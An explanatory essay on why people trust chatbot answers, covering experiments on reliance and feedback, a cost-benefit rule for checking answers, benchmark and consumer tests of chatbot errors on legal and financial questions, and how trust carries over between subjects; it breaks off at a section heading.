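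The researchers told the assistant which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. The fifth question was one the student had felt unsure about in the first two experiments. In the third experiment, it was one the student had answered correctly and with high confidence, so the assistant had to argue for a wrong answer. After each conversation, the researchers told some students the correct answer and told others nothing.

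| Fifth question, and whether students learned the correct answers | Adopted the assistant's answer after it had been right four times | After it had been right twice | After it had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure, learned the answers | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Student unsure, did not learn them | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Student confident and correct, learned the answers | 67% | not tested | 21% |
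| Student confident and correct, did not learn them | 38% | not tested | 48% |

Among students who never learned the correct answers, the assistant's record made no detectable difference to how much they relied on it. The gap between 38 and 48 percent could easily be chance. Students who did learn the correct answers relied on the assistant much less after it had been wrong four times, though 61 percent still followed it on a question they were unsure about.

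The students noticed some of the errors. They felt confident about the first four questions, and when the assistant disagreed with them in the first conversation of the second experiment, it persuaded 88 percent if it was right and 54 percent if it was wrong. Afterward, even those who had received no feedback rated the always-wrong assistant as being wrong more often than the always-right one (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale). But this impression was too weak to affect what they did on the fifth question.

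The experiments also raise doubt about whether useful answers lower scrutiny at all. Without feedback, students' readiness to adopt the assistant's answers was high from the start and showed no systematic change over the first four conversations. With feedback, a good record did seem to make the assistant more persuasive. The always-right assistant persuaded 80 percent of the students it disagreed with in the first conversation and 95 percent in the fourth. In a fourth experiment, also with feedback, students followed AI advisors 83 percent of the time and human advisors 65 percent, and a record of right answers increased reliance on the AI more than on the humans.

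So Carol may have been uncritical from her first question, in which case the forty answers mattered mainly because none of them gave her a reason to become more careful. But four short conversations can't show what happens over months. The assistant was also instructed to persuade, unlike an ordinary chatbot. And because the researchers told students not to use outside sources, the experiments measured how much students relied on the assistant, not how often people check its answers.

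### When checking is worth the trouble

To call Carol complacent, we need a standard for how much she should check. A simple one is that she should check an answer when

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the answer is wrong, *L* is what she would lose by acting on a wrong answer and *C* is the cost of checking. The product *p* × *L* is the expected loss.

Suppose Carol asks a chatbot for a short email thanking a colleague. The email has a 5 percent chance of containing a mistake, which would cause embarrassment she would pay €2 to avoid, so the expected loss is 10 cents. Asking a friend to check it would take ten minutes, which she values at €3, so it is sensible to send it unchecked. This would be true even if half of the chatbot's emails contained a mistake, since the expected loss would then be €1. Many of Carol's earlier decisions not to check were probably of this kind.

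The result can be very different for legal questions. Suppose a user values an hour of research time at €20. Her expected loss from relying on the chatbot depends on what is at stake and on which estimate of its reliability she uses.

| Loss if the answer is wrong | Expected loss if the chatbot is 98% reliable (41/42) | Expected loss if it is 86% reliable (6/7) |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | €2 | €14 |
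| €300 | €7 | €43 |
| €1,200 | €29 | €171 |

At Carol's inflated estimate of 98 percent, checking an answer is worthwhile only if an error could lose her more than €840. At 86 percent, the threshold is €140. The choice of estimate therefore affects her decision only when the possible loss is between those amounts. Under either estimate, she should check an answer that could lose her whole €1,200 deposit, but not one with €100 at stake. In a €300 dispute about cleaning charges, counting all forty answers as right would lead her to skip a check that she ought to make.

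The rule assumes that a check always finds the error. If it might not, the user should multiply the expected loss by the chance that it does. Carol's search for the deposit limit, for example, could again lead her to the neighboring government's page. If such a search would catch only half of the errors, an hour of it would be worth about €14 to Carol if she believed the chatbot was 98 percent reliable, and she would skip it even with €1,200 at stake. At 86 percent reliability, it would be worth about €86, so she should still do it.

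Many people say they do a rough version of this calculation when deciding whether to check an answer. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 38 percent of users said they always checked the information, 51 percent said they checked selectively and 11 percent said they never did. A quarter said their decision depended on the consequences of an error. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%," but put their trust at 70 to 80 percent when the information had to be correct. Another was more likely to check when an error would matter more, when they knew less about the subject and when the answer seemed less logical.

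These are self-reports and may be flattering. Some participants said they always checked but also admitted to relying uncritically on summaries. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66 percent of employees relied on output from language models without verifying it. That is hard to reconcile with a survey in which only 11 percent said they never check, although the two differed in their questions and respondents.

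*The Decision to Verify* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants searched for information with a chatbot and had fact-checking tools available. Although 87 percent used at least one tool at some point, some people with high trust in chatbots accepted answers without checking. Others asked the same chatbot to confirm its answers, which is little help if it repeats its errors consistently. Trust can therefore affect how people check as well as whether they do. These habits also suggest a weakness in the rule. Carol is supposed to compare a loss with a cost, but she has no good way to estimate one quantity, *p*, and her forty answers were about emails and travel.

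### Errors that people do notice

When users learn that an answer was wrong, their trust usually falls. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) measured this fall with a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an answer and a confidence figure from a simulated AI system. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could know the answers and the confidence figure was the main clue. Participants decided whether each answer was right and bet up to 10 cents on their decision. They then learned whether the system had been right and how much they had won or lost.

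In the control group, the system was right about 70 percent of the time and showed higher confidence in its right answers than in most of its wrong ones. A second group saw the same pattern, except that answers 11 to 15 were all wrong and had confidence figures between 70 and 100 percent. After those five errors, this group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 in the control group. Its members also became worse at judging the system, making correct decisions 78 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent in the control group. Right answers with low confidence figures reduced bets less than the confident errors did.

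A further experiment varied the number of confident errors. One error had no clear effect on the bets. Three lowered them by 0.8 cents and five by 1.4 cents, while seven or nine lowered them no more than five did. In the final 20 questions, people who had seen five errors still bet less than the control group (5.3 cents against 6.8), even though they correctly judged whether the system was right almost as often (90 percent of the time against 92). Bets are an imperfect measure of trust in the system because people bet on their own decision, which could be that the system was wrong. Someone who bet little may have doubted their own judgment as much as the system's.

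Dhuliawala and colleagues also tested whether people learned where the errors were. They mixed trivia questions with mathematics questions and placed the confidently wrong answers in only one of the two subjects. Afterward, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the subject with the errors and by 0.53 cents on the other. People distinguished between the subjects, but errors in one also reduced their trust in the system on the other.

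The same pattern appears with a generative tool. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written description. One, three or five of the attempts failed, depending on the group. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, knowing they would receive 50 cents if it produced the right diagram. Their bids averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

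Bids fell as errors increased, as one would expect, but by surprisingly little. A person who didn't mind risk and expected the tool to succeed as often as it had in the demonstration would bid up to 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five. People shown the best record bid far less than it was worth, and those shown the worst bid only a little less. Participants may have doubted their own ability to write the description, which would lower every bid. Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on easy diagrams, being more surprising, to lower bids more than failures on hard ones, but the difference was only about a cent and could have been chance.

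Reports from everyday use are more mixed. When Ryser and colleagues asked how hallucinations had affected people's trust, 49 percent said it was unchanged, 20 percent said it was slightly lower and 31 percent said it was much lower. Some of the last group apparently lost trust because of the survey itself, which gave an example of a hallucination. One of them had often used ChatGPT to summarize texts and, after learning from the survey that such errors happen, wondered whether to stop using it altogether. Any errors in the earlier summaries had not had that effect.

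### How algorithm aversion fits with complacency

Researchers call the opposite problem algorithm aversion. Anthis and colleagues describe it as people's tendency to stop using fairly simple algorithms after seeing even minor mistakes, and to judge an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a human advisor's. People can be both too forgiving of machines and too harsh on them if they respond strongly to the errors they notice and not at all to the ones they miss.

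A chatbot that is wrong 10 percent of the time can lead some users to trust it too much and others to abandon it too soon. If a hundred people each ask it forty questions and notice one error in five, about 45 of them will notice no errors and will tend to overestimate its reliability. The other 55, mainly through luck, will notice at least one error, and some of them may stop using the chatbot. A single noticed error should lower a user's estimate of its reliability only from 41/42 to 40/42, or about 95 percent, so giving up at that point is an overreaction unless the error was very harmful or revealed a more general problem.

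The experiments partly support this account. The low bets at the end of the trivia game look like aversion, because they persisted through dozens of answers with reasonable confidence figures. But students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues often followed an assistant they knew had been wrong four times out of four. One difference is that this assistant could argue for its answers. In the third experiment, 42 percent of students adopted a wrong answer after a conversation, compared with 17 percent after a message that only stated the answer. Much of the earlier research on algorithm aversion involved systems that gave a number or a choice and couldn't explain away a mistake. A chatbot can apologize, give reasons and sound just as sure about the next answer, so the earlier findings may overstate how quickly users will give up on one.

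### Whether months of use make people less careful

Carol's forty questions spanned several months, but most experiments last under an hour. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that most research on decisions made with AI covers single sessions, so nobody can tell whether the effects persist. Few experiments from 2025 or 2026 seem to have followed the same chatbot users beyond one session.

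Trust can change even within a session. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), 302 participants reported their trust repeatedly while writing with a language model. Their trust rose by an average of 0.11 points per turn on a seven-point scale, and their confidence in their own ability fell by about the same amount. But trust was stable for 76.5 percent of participants and rose steadily for only 15.6 percent, mostly people who had started with lower trust. This agrees with the undergraduates' behavior, since most people already trusted the model at the start and the conversation had little effect on that trust.

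*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) analyzed a month of repeated conversations in which an AI helped people judge whether claims were true. People agreed with the AI in 20.9 percent of the conversation in the first week and 28.5 percent in the last, while the measure of their independent thinking stayed between 6 and 8 percent. Agreement differed significantly across the weeks overall, but the difference between the first week and the last was not significant. Greater agreement isn't necessarily complacency, because the AI did help people while they were using it, and agreeing with a helpful advisor is often right.

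*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* also mentions work by Kahr and others on a series of legal decisions, which is closer to Carol's situation. Trust changed over the series depending on how accurate the AI was, what kind of explanation it gave and when its errors occurred. In a study of chess players, improvement over time depended on how the players chose to use the AI's feedback. Neither result shows whether a long run of useful answers makes people check less.

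A direct test would give the same wrong answer about a deposit to newcomers and to people with months of experience, let them search the web, and record who did. This comparison could still mislead, because people who notice errors early may stop using the chatbot, as a few people in Ryser and colleagues' survey had begun to do. The experienced group would then contain more people who had never noticed an error. They might check less because experience had made them complacent, or because they were already less inclined to check. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign people to months of use and measure how often they checked at the beginning and at the end.

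## How often chatbots are wrong about law and money

To decide whether an answer is worth checking, Carol needs some idea of *p*, the chance that it is wrong. Researchers can't give her a single figure. In two 2026 tests of legal citations, both without web search, error rates ranged from almost zero to more than 94 percent.

### Why there is no single rate

A chatbot's error rate depends on which questions researchers ask, whether the model can search the web, whether it may decline to answer, and what counts as an error. The same model will do well on famous facts and badly on obscure ones. A grader who counts only invented laws as errors will find fewer errors than one who also counts missing warnings.

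The two OpenAI models' results on SimpleQA showed how much declining to answer can affect a model's error rate. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found a similar gap between two small models that were right equally often. Gemma-2-9B hallucinated on 58.7 percent of the questions, while Llama-3.1-8B, which declined to answer far more of them, hallucinated on only 30 percent.

Another complication is what researchers divide the errors by. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built a benchmark of 6,000 short questions on 42 topics, including legal and business ones. They kept only questions that they thought an expert would be needed to answer. One, for example, asks for the 2020 Privy Council case on remoteness of damage in contract law. The models have no search tool, and their instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. The benchmark defines the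 hallucination rate as

wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

This formula measures only how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one, so a model that answers most questions correctly can still have a high rate.

| Model and date of the scores | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of definite answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
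| Claude 4.5 Haiku, November 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | 58% |
| GPT-5 (high), November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max), September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% | 26% |

The labels "high" and "max" refer to how much reasoning the model does before answering. "Definite answers" are those that were either right or wrong. Several percentages are approximate because they come from subtracting or dividing rounded scores.

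Fable 5.1 answered two-thirds of these difficult questions correctly and usually gave a wrong answer to the rest instead of declining. Haiku has a much lower hallucination rate, but it can answer so few of these questions correctly that more than half of its definite answers are wrong. If Carol already has a definite answer, she needs to know what share of the chatbot's definite answers are wrong. The hallucination rate is more useful for predicting whether a chatbot will decline a question it can't answer correctly. The lowest rate on the benchmark's leaderboard, 1 percent, belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that evidently declines almost every such question.

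The overall score on *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. In November 2025 the best of 36 models, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. Only three models scored above zero, the score a program would get by declining every question. By 5 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard with 44, and Fable 5.1 had 43. The best models have therefore become much more reliable on such questions in less than a year.

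Carol can't simply use Fable's 26 percent as her *p*. Her question about the deposit is probably easier than the benchmark's questions, since many websites state the time limit, and her chatbot may be able to search for it. But the benchmark's questions include all the necessary context, while Carol may forget to say which country she lives in.

### Tests on legal questions

The best-known early figures come from two studies involving Stanford researchers. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) asked four models about US federal court cases, including whether a case existed and how the court had decided it. Hallucination rates ranged from 58 percent for GPT-4 to 88 percent for Llama 2, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026). *Large Legal Fictions* didn't count declining to answer as a hallucination, but this made little difference to most of the results because the models rarely declined.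 The main exception was requests for quotations.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and Surani (2024) tested research tools sold to lawyers, which search a collection of legal documents before they answer. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to adjust a study to suit its results. LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" legal citations, but the tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated between 17 and 33 percent of the time. GPT-4 did worse, so searching legal documents probably helped.

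Some of those errors are hard to catch even for a reader who checks. In *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill*, the lawyer Brandan Davies (2026) points out that a reader may find the cited case on a court's website and feel reassured. The reader would have to study the case more closely to see whether the judge said what the chatbot claims.

Developers have since replaced the general models in both studies, but newer models haven't always done better. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1 hallucinated citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

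In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen and Yin (2026) gave 21 models about 24,000 tasks based on US case law. On tasks that required recalling the right authorities from memory, 20 of the 21 models gave misleading answers more than 94 percent of the time, meaning they named specific authorities that were wrong or had little overlap with the right ones. Larger models and models trained on legal text did only a little better.

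The figure of almost zero comes from *NitiBench+* (2026), which tested 33 models on Thai law. When they cited legislation from memory, the 13 proprietary models invented few or no citations. Some of the others did much worse, including OpenThai 2.0 Legal, which invented 19.4 percent of the sections it cited. Most of the invented citations named a law that doesn't exist, and the rest named a nonexistent section of a real law.

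These results differ partly because the researchers defined errors differently. In the Thai test, a citation was an error only if the law or section didn't exist, so a real section that had nothing to do with the question would pass. In the American test, citing a real case was still an error if it was the wrong one. The American tasks were probably also harder, because a country has a limited number of statutes and many documents mention them, whereas the training text may mention a particular court decision only once or twice. The two tests also used different sets of models.

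*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested several models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal, which rules on public procurement disputes. In the written test, every model scored zero for its use of legal provisions. The models sometimes cited statutes that didn't exist, and they also applied real provisions where they were irrelevant. The examiners still thought the models did exceptionally well on style and language, which are the qualities a lay reader can judge.

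### Tests on financial questions

In September 2025 the British consumer organization Which? asked six AI tools 40 common questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights. Its experts, including members of its money and legal helplines, graded 228 answers. Overall scores ranged from 55 percent for Meta AI to 71 percent for Perplexity, with ChatGPT at 64 percent. The experts marked relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility (such as advising the user to consult a professional) as well as accuracy, so the scores are not accuracy rates.

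The researchers included a deliberate mistake in one question. They asked how to invest their £25,000 annual allowance for ISAs, which are tax-free British savings and investment accounts, although the allowance was only £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the tax rules, according to Laughlin in *Can you trust AI?* Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected the figure, and Meta AI and Perplexity also suggested what to do with the other £5,000. One question can't show which tool is generally better at noticing mistakes, and Meta AI came last overall despite correcting this one.

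The legal answers contained similar errors. For example, Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) and Meta AI said that customers with slow broadband could leave any contract without a penalty. That is true only if the provider has signed up to a voluntary code.

In 2026 Which? tested the free versions of five tools on 15 questions about personal finance. This time it published separate marks for accuracy, which ranged from 58 percent for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67 percent for Gemini. (The marks are averages of experts' grades, so 58 percent doesn't mean that 42 percent of the answers were false.) The tools did best on questions with standard, easily found answers, such as how much the state pension is worth. On other questions, Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024, and when asked for the best savings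 rates, ChatGPT named a product that didn't exist.

Google objected that 15 questions are not a representative sample, a fair criticism of the exact percentages. OpenAI said its own tests of ChatGPT with search enabled had given different results. Which? also sells financial guidance, so it has some interest in the findings, but it explained its grading and published the companies' replies.

Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) takes its headline figure from a test by Saturn, a company that sells software to financial advisers. In July 2026, Saturn had an experienced paraplanner, someone who prepares financial plans for advisers, put 121 British money questions to 18 models five times each. An answer passed only if it contained every figure, deadline, rule and warning that a qualified adviser would consider essential, according to Mint's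 *Trusting AI with your money is subject to market risks*. The 17 current models passed 43 percent of the time. The other 57 percent therefore includes answers that were true but incomplete, and the total doesn't separate them from false ones.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had a low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, but Tom's Guide's *AI could be costing you money* reports that it was the worst free model in Saturn's test, failing 82 percent of the time. A model that often declines or gives short answers could do well on a test that penalizes false statements and badly on one that penalizes omissions. The best model in Saturn's test, Claude Opus 5, passed 61 percent of the time.

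Saturn's customers compete with chatbots for people who want advice, so the company benefits if chatbots look unreliable. It also set the standard the answers had to meet. Some of its examples are clear errors, such as the claim that a student's loan repayments would stop if she left the UK permanently. But its percentages are weak evidence until somebody without a commercial interest repeats the test. A study by PsyFi Money, a financial comparison site, is weaker still. Raconteur reports that the study ranked five chatbots on qualities such as beginner-friendliness, which has little to do with accuracy, and comparison sites compete with chatbots for the same readers.

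Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* describes academic research with more favorable results. The models encouraged people to save more, diversify their investments and take less risk as they aged. However, their advice often failed to adjust properly after a shock such as unemployment, and it varied with the wording of the prompt. These findings are consistent with the results from Which? because the principles of saving and diversifying change slowly and appear in many books and articles, so a model could explain them well but still give last year's tax rate.

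### What makes these questions hard

Professional exams are a poor guide to how a chatbot will answer people who need legal or financial advice. The Daily Upside reports that a few models did very well on the final level of the chartered financial analyst exam, including its essay questions, in a study by New York University's Stern School of Business and the AI wealth-management company Goodfin. But exam writers know which rules apply and normally include the facts needed to answer a question, whereas people who ask a chatbot for help often don't know the rules and leave out some of the facts.

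Legal and financial rules differ from place to place. Davies gives the example of someone facing a charge in Kansas whose chatbot cites a promising ruling from Tennessee. A lawyer would have to find out whether Kansas courts follow the same rule before using the ruling. In its 2026 test, Which? asked about travel insurance for existing medical conditions without mentioning the UK. ChatGPT and Gemini replied that insurers look back 60 to 180 days, and ChatGPT cited American websites. British insurers generally want to know about conditions from at least the past two to five years, so a traveler who followed this advice could fail to declare a condition. Naming the country helps but isn't always enough, since the tools in the 2025 test often overlooked differences between the rules in different parts of the UK.

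Chatbots can also be wrong because their information is out of date. Josh Wilson, the journalist who ran the 2026 test, told Rowe in *Can AI replace financial advice?* that chatbots have trouble recognizing which information is the most recent. The best savings rate can change within a week or two, and tax allowances may change every year, but pages with the old figures stay online. A chatbot that searches the web may find one of these pages and accurately repeat an outdated figure.

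The outcome often depends on a fact the user didn't think to mention. Davies describes a business owner who asks whether she can cancel a supply contract because a shipment was late. The chatbot might find the relevant paragraph of the contract, but a lawyer would also ask what she told the supplier when she learned of the delay. The source of Carol's pension is another such fact.

Chatbots are fairly good at asking for obvious missing facts. When Which? asked how much it could borrow for a mortgage, ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked about salary and deposit, while Gemini and Google's AI Overviews asked only about salary. It is less obvious that a question about a late shipment calls for asking about old emails, and Which? didn't test anything so specific.

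Users can also supply wrong facts, like the £25,000 allowance. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* argues that people without lawyers often describe their problems in everyday language and repeat popular misconceptions about the law. It says the model will most likely accept the mistaken premise and build its answer on it. This prediction is reasonable, but the paper assumes it and does not measure how often it happens.

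### Less reliable, or only more costly

None of these tests shows that chatbots are less reliable on law and money than on everyday tasks. Researchers would have to give the same models comparable questions of both kinds and grade the answers by the same standard. AA-Omniscience covers law, business, health and software, but its published scores use a separate scale for each subject, so readers can compare two models on law but can't compare law with health.

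Chatbots also have high error rates on health questions. HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026) reports a study in which experts rated 49.6 percent of chatbots' health answers as problematic. The researchers tested the chatbots in February 2025 and chose topics that attract misinformation, so the result doesn't show whether health is harder or easier for chatbots than pensions. Results varied a good deal by topic, with the chatbots doing best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition and athletic performance.

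Many everyday tasks are hard to include in such a comparison. For example, an email thanking a colleague can be clumsy or too long, but most of it can't be false.

In Saturn's finance test, the models passed 54 percent of the time on simple questions and 12 percent of the time on complex ones with several steps. The strict grading probably exaggerates this gap, because a complex answer has more parts to leave out. But the experts at Which? also gave their highest marks to answers on simple, standard topics. Models are probably less reliable when a question involves several conditions, recent figures or local rules, as legal and financial questions often do. Some everyday questions do too, such as which trains will run on a public holiday.

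Errors about law and money clearly cost more than errors about other subjects. One of the pension answers in Saturn's test would have exposed a saver to a tax charge of up to £17,500. Even with only a 1 percent chance of such an error, the expected loss could be as high as £175, which would justify several hours of checking for someone who values an hour at £20.

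## How trust carries over from one subject to another

All forty answers that satisfied Carol were about emails and travel. If they make her trust the chatbot more when she asks about her pension, this is trust transfer, a change in trust on one subject caused by experience with another. It could easily mislead her, because a chatbot that gives correct train times may still get a pension withdrawal rule wrong.

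### What counts as trust transfer

Carol could also trust the pension answer for reasons unrelated to her earlier questions. She may like the company that makes the chatbot, or trust machines in general. A halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises a person's opinion of others, could also play a part. For example, Carol may assume the chatbot is accurate because it is polite, although politeness is not evidence of accuracy on any subject.

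Suppose a user trusts a chatbot on pensions partly because it seemed to answer her travel questions well, and she then learns that ten of the travel answers were wrong. Any trust that came from those answers should fall, on pensions as well as on travel. Trust based on the company's name or the chatbot's polite tone might not change at all.

*Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2019) treats trust as a function τ(*x*), with a separate value for each task *x*. Trust transfer is then a change in τ(pensions) after Carol has seen the chatbot's results on travel. A survey question such as "How much do you trust ChatGPT?" produces a single number, so it can't detect transfer.

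Trust in the brand may matter less for chatbots than one would expect. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 students while they used Microsoft's Copilot to look up a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. The students already used a lot of Microsoft software at their university, but their trust in Copilot did not seem to depend on that. They relied on what they knew about other chatbots and web search. This is only weak evidence, because the group was small and mostly young, and the study did not test the same chatbot under another company's name.

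### The inference and its weak premise

Trust transfer can be a perfectly sensible inference. Carol's would look like this:

1. The chatbot answered my questions about emails and travel well.
2. Whoever answers questions about emails and travel well usually answers questions about pensions well.
3. So the chatbot will probably answer my question about pensions well.

The first premise is doubtful because nobody checked the forty answers. Even if all of them were right, the conclusion would still depend on the second premise.

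It is often reasonable to trust a person on a new subject because they were reliable on another. A friend who gives reliable travel advice is probably careful and honest about other subjects too, so if she knows nothing about pensions, she will probably say so. And someone who can explain pension withdrawal rules fluently has usually had to study them. A chatbot can write fluently about those rules even if its training text didn't include the correct ones, and it may guess where the friend would have admitted that she didn't know.

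Good answers about emails and travel are weak evidence that a chatbot is good on pensions, because nearly every chatbot can give them. They are stronger evidence about a person, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose half of Carol's acquaintances are good on pensions, and 90 percent of those would also give her forty good answers about emails and travel, compared with 30 percent of the others. An acquaintance who has given forty good answers then has a 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 75 percent chance of being good on pensions. Now suppose half of all chatbots are good on pensions, and 95 percent of those would give forty good answers, compared with 90 percent of the others. Forty good answers from a chatbot then raise the chance from 50 percent to only 51 percent.

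People nevertheless seem to apply the second premise to machines. Seymour and colleagues cite experiments that found a "general intelligence bias", a tendency to see an AI system as a unified intelligence even after evidence to the contrary. They also cite findings that people expect a system with a humanlike interface to do better on tasks suited to human intelligence, and that non-experts bring expectations from human conversation to language models.

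### Uneven capability

The best-known evidence against the second premise comes from management consulting. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) describes a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and others (2023) on consultants at Boston Consulting Group. AI substantially improved the consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. Dell'Acqua and others called the boundary between the two kinds of task a "jagged technological frontier".

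The consultants' professional skill was evidently not enough for them to find that boundary. But this doesn't show that their trust carried over from the tasks the AI did well, because people who trusted the AI from the start would have made the same mistakes. The experiment is also three years old, and newer models may be good at the tasks that went badly.

Gans offers a mathematical model of what uneven capability means for users. He imagines the possible questions laid out along a line. The AI knows the right answer at certain points and has to estimate everything in between. If two neighboring known points are at *a* and *b*, the expected squared error at a question *x* between them is

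σ²(*x*) = (*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*)/(*b* − *a*)

This is 1 × 1/2 = 0.5 in the middle of a gap of length 2, and 4 × 4/8 = 2, four times as large, in the middle of a gap of length 8. The user sees a fluent answer in both places and doesn't know where the gaps are.

Gans compares the line to a bridge whose planks sag between pylons. If 2-meter and 8-meter spans alternate, the average span is 5 meters. But a person crossing the bridge walks 20 percent of the distance on short spans and 80 percent on long ones, so the average span they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. When the pylons stand at random, the average span a walker experiences is exactly twice the true average. Someone who considers spans of up to 6 meters safe and knows only the engineer's average of 5 meters would wrongly think the bridge safe.

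A better chatbot can make fewer errors on every subject and remain as uneven as before, and most of a user's questions may still fall where it is weakest. This may be why surprising failures continue while benchmark scores improve. A user who could see where the chatbot was reliable would use it there and avoid it elsewhere. Users can learn this from experience, but in Gans's theoretical model they learn slowly when questions differ in many ways.

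The model is theoretical and contains no data about real chatbots. It also assumes that users' questions fall evenly along the line. People probably ask more often about common subjects, which the training text covers well, so they would meet fewer errors than the model predicts. That would make it more dangerous for Carol to carry her trust over to other subjects, because she has spent months asking about well-covered ones and could reasonably assume that the chatbot is as reliable on the rest.

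### Trust in a robot, task by task

Soh and colleagues' experiment was early evidence that people transfer trust between a machine's tasks. The 32 participants, most of them in their twenties, watched a robot pick up objects or move around a room, and a simulated self-driving car drive through junctions or park. For each machine, participants first sorted twelve tasks by kind and difficulty. They rated their trust in the machine on three of the tasks, using a seven-point scale, then watched it succeed at two tasks or fail at two, and rated their trust on the same three again.

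After watching a household robot attempt a task, participants trusted it about equally on that task and on others of the same kind, with ratings differing by an average of 0.28 points. For tasks of the other kind, the difference was 1.78 points. One participant trusted the robot with a can of chips because the can was shaped like the soda bottle the robot had just picked up. Whether the robot succeeded or failed, ratings changed most for tasks of the same kind, but they also changed for the other kind.

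The evidence that trust transfers between different kinds of task is weaker than it looks. Soh and colleagues measured the change in trust ratings as an absolute difference, so a participant who circled 4 the first time and 5 the second for no particular reason added to the total. Such random variation could account for some of the change on dissimilar tasks, though it can't explain why ratings changed more for similar ones.

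The participants also answered a general questionnaire about their trust in the robot. Their answers correlated strongly (0.93 to 0.94) with their trust on tasks of the same kind and difficulty as those they had watched, but less strongly (0.5 to 0.6) with their trust on tasks of the other kind. A person's general trust is therefore a poor guide to how much they will trust the robot with an unfamiliar task.

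Difficulty also affected how far trust carried over. Among participants who had watched the car succeed, trust in easier tasks differed from trust in the watched task by 1.25 points, and trust in harder tasks differed by 2.43 points. People assumed a car that could manage a hard maneuver could manage an easy one, but were less ready to assume the reverse. If Carol thinks pension rules are harder than travel plans, this should limit how much trust she transfers. But people's sense of what is hard doesn't fit language models very well. For example, DeepSeek-V3 could write fluent prose and still miscount the Ds in DEEPSEEK.

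One of Soh and colleagues' statistical models describes the process with a measure of how similar two tasks seem. In simplified form it is

*k* = exp(−*d*²)

where *d* is the distance between the tasks in people's minds. After one success, the person's estimate of the robot's ability on another task rises in proportion to *k*. At a distance of 0.5, *k* is 0.78, so most of the effect carries over. At a distance of 2, it is 0.02, and almost none does. Models built this way predicted people's trust on new tasks better than earlier ones that gave the robot a single trust value.

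How much trust Carol transfers between travel and pensions would therefore depend on how similar they seem to her. The subjects have little in common, but she asks about both in the same window and gets answers in the same style, which could make them seem more alike than they are.

### What people infer from a single answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied the same question with language models. They showed people a question and asked how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. Then they showed them how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such judgments, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks, including law and business.

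When the researchers paired questions at random, most people didn't change their estimate at all. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for instance, should hardly affect how well people expect a model to do basic arithmetic. This is good evidence that trust is partly specific to a subject. To study cases where people did revise their estimates, the researchers had to search for pairs of questions likely to have that effect.

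Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict from the text of two questions whether a person would change their estimate. It reached an AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. Predictions based only on whether the first answer was right reached 0.60, and adding whether the two questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69. People were therefore responding to what the questions were about, not just to whether they came from the same task.

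People's expectations didn't always match what the models could do. In one case, people saw Llama 2 correctly work out a player's position at the end of a soccer match after several players had swapped places. They became more confident that it would solve an almost identically worded problem, but it got that one wrong. In another case, it answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy correctly but failed to identify which of two actions was clearly wrong, which a person who knows Hume can normally do.

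The survey measured the effect of one answer at a time, from a model that people knew nothing about. Carol has seen forty answers from one chatbot, and many small changes in her trust could add up to a large one. But forty answers about emails and travel might affect her trust in its pension advice no more than one answer about a sitcom affects people's trust in a model's arithmetic.

### Whether beliefs carry into a new task

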